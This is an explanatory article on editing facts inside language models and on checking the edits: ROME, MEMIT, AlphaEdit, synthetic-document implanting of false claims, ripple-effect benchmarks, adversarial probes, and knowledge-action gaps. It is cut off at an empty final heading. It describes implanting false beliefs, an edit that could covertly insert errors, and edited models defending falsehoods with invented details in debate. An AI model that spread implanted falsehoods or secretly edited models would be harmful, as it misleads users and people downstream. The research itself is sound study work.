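Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web texts to implant one claim in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

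The detailed description matters because a single sentence leaves too much open. For example, another of the claims, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, doesn't specify whether a year on Earth would have a different length. Documents that answered this differently would teach the model contradictory facts. With a detailed description, the documents can be consistent without repeating the same sentences.

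Slocum and colleagues compared the generated documents with simple paraphrases of the description, and found that diversity was also important for getting models to apply the claim in new contexts. This may be because a model trained on paraphrases can lower its loss by memorising a few wordings, whereas diverse documents, such as a travel guide and an engineering paper, have little in common except the claim.

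Without the tag and the web texts, the trained model brings up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. This may be because training only on documents about the Space Needle teaches the model that any text is likely to be about the Space Needle. If so, the web texts counter that expectation, and the tag gives the model a cue to associate with the unusually high share of Space Needle documents.

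### Cost, reach and reversibility

The simplest alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and state the fact in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues included this method in their comparison. They had a Claude model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and kept the one that was best at making the target model treat the false claim as true.

| Method | Cost | Reach | How to undo it |
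|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | No training, but the text takes up space in every request | Answers in that conversation, if the model accepts the claim | Delete the text |
| ROME | About 2 seconds per fact on GPT-2, after estimating C once | One fact about one subject, in one direction | Subtract the added matrix |
| MEMIT | About 9 hours for 10,000 facts on GPT-J | Thousands of such facts | Subtract the changes to all edited layers |
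| AlphaEdit | Little more than MEMIT, after calculating P once | As for MEMIT, with more protection for other facts | Subtract the changes to all edited layers |
| Synthetic document finetuning | Writing and training on tens of thousands of documents for one claim | A claim with its background and consequences | Remove the added weights, if they are separate |

Synthetic documents take by far the most resources per fact. Meng and colleagues mention methods that can make direct editing even faster by first training a separate network to produce the weight changes. Each edit then takes about a tenth of a second, but training the network takes hours to days. At 10,000 edits, the one they tested alongside MEMIT did no better than the unedited model. For a fact that changes every week, using the prompt takes the fewest resources. It is also the only option in the table for people who can't access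 a model's weights.

Synthetic documents take more resources than direct edits, but their effects extend further. In the comparison by Slocum and colleagues, both the prompt and the documents led the model to apply a claim in related tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. The test somewhat disadvantaged AlphaEdit, which expects a subject and a new object. The researchers had to split each description into single sentences and rewrite each one as a separate edit, which could easily lose consequences that depend on several sentences. Even so, the result suggests that AlphaEdit may be a poor choice for changing more than an isolated fact. How far the prompt's effect extends depends on whether the model accepts what it reads, and the model's weights still hold the old fact.

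Anyone who has kept a copy of the original weights can easily reverse every change in the table. Without a copy, reversing a change depends on what the editor recorded. ROME adds L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ to one matrix, so an editor who saved the vectors L and C⁻¹k can subtract the edit later. Removing a single fact from a batch is harder, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate all the changes in a batch together, and each later batch starts from weights that earlier batches have altered. Subtracting one fact's part would leave the others slightly wrong. The same problem arises if one set of added weights stores several claims from synthetic documents.

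Someone who receives an edited model may not know that it was edited. This matters because an edit takes only a few seconds of computation and could insert an error instead of correcting one. ROME leaves a trace, however, because every row of the matrix it adds is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regularity can help to identify the edited layer.

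## Checking whether a changed fact has taken hold

After an edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, a model may complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" but still give a tourist directions to Seattle. Researchers therefore use a range of checks, from repeating the edited prompt to arguing with the model about the new fact. An edit can pass several of these checks even if the model doesn't use the new fact consistently.

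### The edited prompt, its paraphrases and unrelated facts

The easiest check is to repeat the prompt used for the edit. Many studies count the edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. But a third answer may be more probable than both, so the model won't necessarily give the new one. Park and colleagues also apply a stricter rule, which requires every token of the new answer to be the model's most probable next token.

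A model that meets the stricter rule may still depend on the exact wording of the question. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edit a model's answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and then ask "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" One method they test, GRACE, stores edits in an added memory and leaves the original weights unchanged. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it scored 99.9% on the edited questions but 36.6% on the paraphrases. Another method, MEMIT, scored 96.7% and 88.6%.

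Text before the question can also affect whether the model gives the new answer. Park and colleagues preceded the edited prompt with sentences about the subject, the old answer, the new answer or something related to these. Models edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer 91.0% of the time on average, compared with 74.5% for those edited with MEMIT.

A model that now places every Seattle landmark in Paris would pass all these tests, so researchers also ask about facts that should stay the same, usually facts about similar subjects. General benchmarks are a poor substitute. After Park and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change 1,000 facts in an 8-billion-weight LLaMA 3 model, 100 at a time, the model's average score on six tests of general ability fell only from 63.4 to 62.2. But it gave the right answer for only 31.0% of the facts about similar subjects, all of which it had answered correctly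 before the changes.

This check needs a suitable reference answer. On ZsRE, a widely used question set, the unedited LLaMA 3 model rarely gave the dataset's answer in the expected form. When Park and colleagues kept only the items where it did, 144 of 19,086 remained. They therefore compared the edited model's answers with the same model's answers before editing.

A good score shows only that the edit left the sampled facts unchanged. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes come mainly from correlations in a model's internal representations, and argues that these may differ from what people regard as related. If so, testing only the facts that seem related to a person could miss those most likely to change unintentionally.

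### Ripple effects

Some other facts ought to change after an edit. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such further changes ripple effects. They write a fact as a triple (e, r, o), such as (Messi, team, Inter Miami), and an edit as

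(e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

The ripple effect of an edit is the set of other triples that a model has to add, change or delete to fit the edit. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France would also change which country the Colosseum is in. This set can be very large. The RippleEdits benchmark covers only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate its six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows a question for each criterion and the scores that Park and colleagues later measured over 100 separate edits to facts about popular subjects. Their own method, SUIT, removes the components that many subjects share before it calculates an edit.

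| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer | AlphaEdit (%) | SUIT (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince | 21.0 | 25.7 | 18.8 |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 48.2 | 49.7 | 25.6 |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
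| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 13.1 |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.4 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before | 59.7 | 50.0 | 22.0 |

AlphaEdit does best when the question names Prince and asks about his siblings. This may be because an edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name, and the questions about Carminowe and Paisley Park Records don't contain the name "Prince". The edited layers are near the beginning of the network, so the model may already have passed them by the time it has identified Prince as the label's founder.

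A score of exactly zero for all three methods could also mean that few questions of this type were left after filtering. Park and colleagues don't report how many were left or which model they scored, though it was probably one of the three models with 6 to 8 billion weights that they used for most of their experiments. *ChainEdit*, a 2025 paper that uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts, calls logical generalisation the hardest category, but it gives this as a reason for targeting the category, not as a finding from comparing scores.

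The original benchmark contains 4,000 edits: 2,000 facts recently added to the Wikidata database, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. It has roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had changed the answer to the original prompt, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. They could therefore be fairly sure that a wrong answer came from a failure to spread the edit to related facts. Average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and a third method ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit.

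Popular subjects were harder. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a model stores many more related facts about a famous person. AlphaEdit's 21.0% is therefore a result for the harder case. The two studies can't be compared directly, though. Every method in the older study scored at least 86.8% on aliases, but MEMIT scored only 13.1% in the newer one.

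When an edited model fails a question about a related fact, it usually doesn't give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 such failures from a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights that had been edited with ROME. The model gave the original answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering with phrases such as "unknown" in 45%, and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%. So the edit often damages related facts without updating them.

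Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On the same LLaMA model, it scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME. But the test is lenient for both approaches. The model writes at most 20 tokens, and an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in them, so the model could name Carminowe, then contradict itself, and still pass.

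### Letting the model write freely

Many older scores come from tests in which the model never writes a complete answer by itself. These tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step and checks whether it would choose the correct next one. Suppose the new answer is a four-token name and the model gets only the first token wrong. The test inserts the correct first token, which may make the rest of the name easy to complete, and the model scores 3/4. In ordinary use, the model would have continued from its own wrong token and probably named someone else.

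These tests also stop once the answer reaches its expected length, so they miss mistakes after that point. Yang and colleagues let models write to a natural stopping point. They also put instructions before the question and had a language model judge whether the answer was right. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing sets, and they tested each edit on questions the model had answered wrongly beforehand.

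The results below are for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. FT-M is a form of further training, MEND uses a separate network to calculate the edit, and WISE, like GRACE, stores edits in added memory.

| Method | Usual test (%) | Free answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |

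The average for free answers is 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. The new questions were somewhat harder, but that isn't the main cause of the gap, because scores also fell on older benchmarks. Across three models, the average fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, the benchmark that accompanied ROME.

The two memory-based methods lower the average, which would be 52% without them. Yang and colleagues found that models edited with these methods often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. This might not affect a program that reads only the first few words, but it would mislead a person reading the whole reply. ROME and MEMIT still scored 69.1% and 64.9% on free answers with the newer Llama 3 model, so the edits often work, though far less reliably than the usual scores suggest.

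AlphaEdit, which wasn't among the six methods, does well under Park and colleagues' strict rule, with 97.3% of edited facts passing after 1,000 edits to LLaMA 3. Teacher forcing can't have inflated this score, because a model that always picks its most probable token would write the whole answer correctly for every fact that passes. But the rule also doesn't check what the model writes after the answer.

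### Many edits in sequence

Each edit in that table started from a fresh copy of the model. This keeps side effects small, but someone who maintains a model would have to make new edits on top of old ones. When Yang and colleagues did this, the average success rate for free answers fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits.

Park and colleagues varied how many facts they changed at a time. Inserting 1,000 facts one at a time means changing the weights 1,000 times, while inserting them in batches of 100 means changing the weights ten times. The table gives results for LLaMA 3 under the strict rule. The last column shows how often the model still answered correctly about neighbouring subjects.

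| Edits | Method | New fact (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbouring facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, one at a time | MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 90.2 | 16.5 |
| | SUIT | 99.6 | 89.5 | 71.9 |
| 1,000, in batches of 100 | MEMIT | 76.2 | 74.0 | 28.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| | SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |
| 5,000, in batches of 100 | AlphaEdit | 89.7 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
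| | SUIT | 95.8 | 58.2 | 19.5 |

MEMIT made the model useless when it inserted facts one at a time. AlphaEdit kept the new facts but lost old ones. SUIT did much better at 1,000 edits, but by 5,000 it had also lost most of the neighbouring facts. A method that passes at one number of edits may therefore fail at a larger one, so the test should include at least as many edits as the planned use.

The looser rule misses much of this damage. After 5,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model still rated the correct answer about a neighbouring subject as more probable than the inserted one 61.7% of the time, but it stated the correct answer only 12.8% of the time. In roughly half of all cases, the model had not adopted the inserted answer but no longer gave the correct one either.

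### Twenty-four false claims

These checks mostly ask for short answers, but a person who believes something also acts on it and defends it. Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and test this in use, under challenge and in the activations. They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, usually one claim at a time:

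| Class | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
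| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

For each claim they compared a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning.

The tests of use test the claim only indirectly. For the false claim that cakes usually bake at 450 °F, the model has to write code for a smart oven or make a web page with a recipe. Other prompts are about consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, or call for a rough estimate, such as the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at high temperatures. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each response fits the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers leave out responses that clearly fit neither.

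The prompt and the documents did well on these tests, and AlphaEdit did poorly. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently help. Even with the prompt and the documents, egregious claims often failed to carry over into practical tasks, but some effects extended to surprisingly distant topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

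Direct questions can't replace these tests. Slocum and colleagues found that diverse training documents were important for getting models to apply a claim in new contexts but hardly affected their answers to direct questions. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description can therefore answer direct questions much like one trained on varied documents, yet be less likely to apply the claim when given a task.

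Scores for the most recent events call for some caution. The researchers chose surprising real events and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened, so the unedited model often already agreed with the false version. When asked directly about these events, the unedited model declined to answer half the time and the trained model 20% of the time, and the scores exclude these refusals.

Plausibility matters for the other claims as well. The probability the unedited model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. Someone planning an edit could use this probability to estimate how hard the edit will be. The credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents made little difference.

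Slocum and colleagues tested whether models bring up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions containing words that might trigger it. For example, a model trained on false claims about an ALS drug might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The tag and the added web texts made such mentions much rarer but did not eliminate them.

### Defending the claim

The next tests pressed the model to reject the implanted claim. In one, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns and pointed out contradictions.

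Here, models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious claims. In debates, the trained models often cited invented details from their training to persuade the other model. AlphaEdit failed these tests too.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the trained models were only pretending that the documents were true. For comparison, they told an unedited model to pretend that the false description was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when it was also told to examine its own reasoning. The trained models behaved differently, so pretence is not a good explanation for most of their answers.

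Longer reasoning didn't help models find the error either. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with six implanted claims, belief in the claims was almost unrelated to the length of reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens. Beyond that, the model mostly repeated itself. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that recipes commonly recommend 350 °F, but its final answer was still 450 °F. In several model families, with up to 72 billion weights, larger models held the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

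The model trained on the false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. With only one of these tests, the researchers would have missed the conflict. Similarly, the Chinese models trained to avoid political subjects could often recognise their own false answers as false when these were presented as someone else's. Because what a model accepts can depend on the task, a check should test both how the model uses the claim and whether it judges the claim to be true.

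### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues then applied linear probes to the implanted claims. They trained the first probe on general knowledge, using 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions. For most claims, except the egregious ones, it classified the false version as true and the true version as false. This held whether the claims came from the prompt or the documents. But models often dropped claims from a prompt when challenged, so passing this test doesn't mean that a model will stick to a claim in an argument.

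A probe trained on ordinary facts might also miss a difference that exists only between implanted and ordinary facts. The researchers therefore used what they call adversarial probes, which they trained to find such a difference:

1. Implant 20 false and 20 true claims in a single Llama model with 8 billion weights, and choose 20 further subjects without implanting anything about them.
2. Save the activations at layer 15 for true and false statements about all 60 subjects.
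3. Train a linear probe to separate true from false on 59 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false.
4. Test the probe on the remaining subject, and repeat this for each of the 60.

If the probe detects an implanted falsehood in step 4, it can't have learned the answer for that subject from its labels. It must be using a feature that this falsehood shares with others and that true statements lack.

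The probes identified most of the false claims. They missed only claims implanted with documents: all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. These two classes are the most plausible, and the probes found no linear difference between the missed claims and true ones.

The probes may recognise an implanted claim by detecting how the model learned it, so their success doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. A person may remember that one fact came from a school lesson and another from an odd magazine article, and believe both. The 20 implanted true claims help to rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because a probe that detected only synthetic training would also classify them as false. Without these true claims, the probes recognised more of the false claims about earlier events.

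Other differences remained. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break one probe into components. Some were related to truth, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal a text seems. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. A claim repeatedly described as surprising in the documents could look different from an ordinary fact even if the model accepts it.

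The reverse inference is also limited, because when the probes miss a claim, there may still be a difference at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Implanting 40 claims at once in a small model also differs from the earlier tests, which used one claim in a much larger model. The activations are most useful as evidence alongside the model's behaviour, as when a claim survives both debate and an adversarial probe.

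### Deciding what else should change

Checking an edit's consequences requires knowing what they should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a single new fact seldom settles this. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many other possible addresses and little reason to prefer one.

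The conclusions to draw from a new fact also depend on what one already believes. Hase and colleagues explain this with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" means the same as "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is some evidence for it. If the apple were the last unseen object, it would settle the matter, but if billions of objects remained unseen, it would be very weak evidence. Two rational observers with different background beliefs can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact. Likewise, a strange answer from an edited model may come from a failed edit or from a reasonable inference based on a belief that nobody checked.

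The RippleEdits example has this problem. In its illustration, Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same after an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe his sibling. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, and applying it to this edit would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's. The edit is also compatible with Carminowe having Prince's mother, or with the two being half-brothers.

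However, the objection doesn't excuse every wrong answer. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince must be Carminowe's sibling. Hase and colleagues also built a setting with known right answers. They trained language models from scratch on noisy sentences made from Wikidata facts, and fitted a statistical model to the same data to calculate exactly how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The edited language models consistently gave different probabilities, so edits also fail to spread when their consequences are well defined.

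Slocum and colleagues use detailed descriptions that settle many of the open choices in advance, such as whether a year keeps its length under the false law of gravity.

No description covers every consequence of a different law of gravity, so the correct answers to some questions remain unsettled. The tests partly avoid this difficulty because a judge only has to decide whether a response fits the false claim better than the true one. For example, a judge can tell that a maintenance budget assumes hotter ovens without knowing the correct budget. But a detailed description makes the test easier in one respect, since the model may have read about a consequence that it would otherwise have had to work out.

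Hase and colleagues also warn that a language model may not have a single set of beliefs, but may express those of different people depending on the context. A better description can't solve this problem. The model that used the false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it in a text could be an example. If so, an edit might change what the model says when it writes as a student solving problems, but not when it writes as a critic.

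The lack of a unique answer matters most for invented facts. When a real prime minister moves, an editor can look up the new address and include it. Half of the edits in RippleEdits are real additions of this kind, and their expected answers come from a database, which may be incomplete or out of date.

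## Testing whether a model uses what it knows

Edited models often fail on questions that combine the new fact with another one. Unedited models may also fail to combine two facts they have stored, or they may judge a situation correctly and then act as if they hadn't. Researchers use the term "knowledge-action gap" for the difference between the information a model demonstrably has and what its outputs or actions reflect.

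### Combining two stored facts

One test question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the age first and then recall the element, but one that has to answer immediately must do both steps within its layers, so it has to retrieve "86" early enough for later layers to use it.

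A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have been trained on texts that contain both her name and "United States", or it may guess the United States because that is often the answer. The paper therefore leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

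*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids such shortcuts by training models on invented facts. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they usually answered two-step questions about these facts correctly, so they had learned the facts and could recall them. Without written reasoning, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training.

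These models can therefore take two steps internally, at least with some facts. It is unclear why a real fact helps, but ordinary training presents a fact in many contexts, which may store it in a form that more layers can use. If so, tests with newly implanted facts will underestimate how well a model combines the facts it learned in ordinary training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test that uses only real facts and includes the question about Tesla. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Some recent models can therefore answer these questions without writing out their reasoning, but not reliably.

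To test this, a researcher should first ask about each fact separately and keep only the questions for which the model gets both facts right. The researcher can then repeat the test and let the model write out its reasoning, to see whether it can combine the facts at all.

### Answering questions that make no sense

Some failures involve only one piece of knowledge. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 science questions with a fault that makes them unanswerable. One asks for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of a classifier with 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall on balanced data. These numbers can't all be right. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, 85% recall means 85 correct detections, and 90% precision then means about nine false alarms, so the accuracy would be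 about 88%. GPT-4 calculated the F1 score anyway, but when asked whether the question had a problem, it answered that the numbers were inconsistent.

The table shows how often four models pointed out the fault in 1,000 test questions.

| Model | Asked to answer (%) | Asked to answer, with a hint that there may be a problem (%) | Asked whether there is a problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
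| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

The last column probably overstates what the models know. All the test questions are faulty, so a model that always answers "yes, there is a problem" would score 100%. Running the same prompts on sound questions would show how often the models raise false alarms. The F1 score example is more convincing than the percentage, because GPT-4 explained what was wrong.

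Ahn and colleagues also read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model recognised a fault in a question when asked about it, but not when answering the question. In about 35% of them, it did arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. For example, it calculated that 93 clubs were left in a deck, although a standard deck has only 13 clubs. In about 25%, it answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

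Ahn and colleagues attribute these failures to models writing one token at a time without first deciding whether to answer or object. They report that training a model on its own judgements and answers, so that it decides first, substantially reduces the problem. All four models in the table are old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

### Calculating the right choice and making another

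In the previous experiment, the model's judgement and its answer came from separate prompts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a gap between the two within a single response. They used the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between buttons that give random rewards. Each button has a different average reward, which the player doesn't know. A player who presses only the best button so far may miss a better one, but trying new buttons uses up presses.

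A standard solution is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. It gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. A common form is

score = average reward + c · √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far, n is how many of them were on this button, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and, after 11 presses, the blue button has paid an average of 0.5 over ten presses and the green button has paid 0.4 on its only press. Blue then scores 0.5 + 0.49 = 0.99 and green scores 0.4 + 1.55 = 1.95, so the algorithm presses green. A button that nobody has pressed has an unlimited score, so the algorithm tries every button at least once.

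Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and choose accordingly. They ran 64 games of 50 rounds. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest really had the highest score, which happened 87% of the time. But even after correct reasoning, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. 58% of the time, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, which they call a greedy choice. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices, so the exact figure is uncertain.

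By this definition, a greedy choice differs from the best one only if the best button is untried. So in most cases, the model had worked out in writing that it should try a new button, then pressed one it had already tried. The written reasoning shows that the information was available, without the need for a probe.

The failure seems specific to exploration. When every button had been pressed once before it began to choose, the 27-billion-weight model performed almost as well as UCB. It could evidently use information about rewards when it didn't have to try something unknown. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, had a different problem. It tended to repeat the most frequent action in its prompt, even if the reward was low.

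Schmied and colleagues also trained the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to higher rewards more likely, and both versions improved. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons a model tried from 50% to 70%. Training can therefore increase exploration, but these results don't show whether it would make the 27-billion-weight model follow its own calculations.

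### Knowing when to use a tool

Many current models can call tools such as search engines and databases. They should use a tool to find today's weather but don't need one to name the capital of France. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks in two ways. In one, the model only had to name the tools that a task required. In the other, it carried out the task and could choose which tools, if any, to call.

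They define the directional gap as

gap = share of tasks with a right judgement and a wrong action − share with a wrong judgement and a right action

A positive gap means that the model judges better than it acts. On tasks that always require tools, the gap was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the version trained to reason. This is the benchmark's clearest evidence that reasoning brings actions into line with judgements, but the two versions differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning before answering.

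The result also doesn't hold for other tasks. The table gives the share of tasks with each outcome, in per cent.

| Tasks | Version | Both right | Only judgement right | Only action right | Both wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools required | Standard | 53.2 | 43.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | +42.6 |
| | Reasoning | 92.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | +2.0 |
| Tools required for some steps | Standard | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 87.8 | −4.4 |
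| | Reasoning | 2.2 | 4.2 | 13.3 | 80.3 | −9.2 |
| No tools required | Standard | 6.3 | 1.8 | 38.9 | 53.0 | −37.2 |
| | Reasoning | 4.8 | 19.9 | 13.6 | 61.8 | +6.3 |

A model can have a small gap because its judgement and action are both wrong. On mixed tasks, the standard version's gap is only −4.4 points, but it gets both wrong 87.8% of the time. When a task requires no tools, the reasoning version recognises this more often than the standard version, but in most of the cases where it does, it calls tools anyway. GPT-5 has a much larger gap on mixed tasks, judging correctly but acting wrongly in 73.6% of them.

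Li and colleagues count any tool call as wrong if the model should be able to do without it, but a model may sensibly check a fact that it isn't sure of. They also used an automated process to label which tools were necessary, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of a sample of those labels. The tasks that always require tools are therefore better evidence of a knowledge-action gap, because a model that skips a necessary tool is missing information it needs.

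### Uncertainty and regret in a grid world

An agent can also make a bad move because it is wrong about its situation or misjudges which outcomes are good. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, has to move through a grid drawn in text, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt always shows the whole grid, and the researchers know the best moves from every position.

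They estimate what the model takes its situation to be from probes on its activations. The probes give probabilities for the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. To estimate which situations the model prefers, the researchers work backwards from its moves and give high values to the situations it tends to move into. The chance of a move is

p(move) = e^(value after this move) / sum of e^(value after each possible move)

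They then calculate how much value the model loses by its move and divide the loss into two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of information

The belief-action gap is the value of the best single move, given the uncertainty about the situation, minus the value of the actual move. The value of information is how much more value the agent could expect if it learned its true situation before moving.

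Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.75 that the agent is just to the right of the key and 0.25 that it is just to the left. Reaching the key is worth 4, and moving away from it is worth 0. The table gives the values of two possible moves.

| Move | Agent is right of the key (0.75) | Agent is left of the key (0.25) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 1 |

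If the model moves right, its belief-action gap is 3 − 1 = 2. An agent that knew its position would always reach the key and get 4, so the value of information is 4 − 3 = 1. The expected regret is 3. If the model had moved left, the gap would be 0 and the regret 1, all of it due to uncertainty. If the model were certain that it was on the right and still moved right, the value of information would be 0 and the whole regret of 4 would be a belief-action gap.

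Okcu and colleagues compared moves the model had to make immediately with moves it made after reasoning. The table gives averages over all 3,194 decisions and over 762 decisions in situations absent from the probes' training data.

| Measure | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | New situations, before | New situations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
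| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded situation (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap even though the probes became less certain about the situation. In new situations, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The model itself may not have become less certain. By the end of its reasoning, its activations may represent the coming move more strongly than the position. The grid is still in the prompt, so the model can use it without storing every detail at the tokens that the probes read.

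The lower gap is also hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the model's own moves, separately for each condition. The resulting value model predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning, hardly more than the 25% expected from choosing among four directions at random, and 45.2% after reasoning. A value model that predicts moves better usually gives the chosen moves higher values, which lowers the gap, so some of the drop from 0.467 to 0.268 may come from the better fit. The two gaps may also be on different scales because the values were fitted separately. The main analysis covers one model on one grid.

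Other results from the study don't depend on these values. In three cases where the model moved into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In the decisions where they also asked six questions about the surroundings, the model's preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases did any answer change between correct and incorrect. When the preference changed from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct in 66 of 161 cases. The model could therefore switch to a worse move without losing any of the information the questions tested, although a question may bring out information that the model wasn't using to choose its move.

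### Steering as a test

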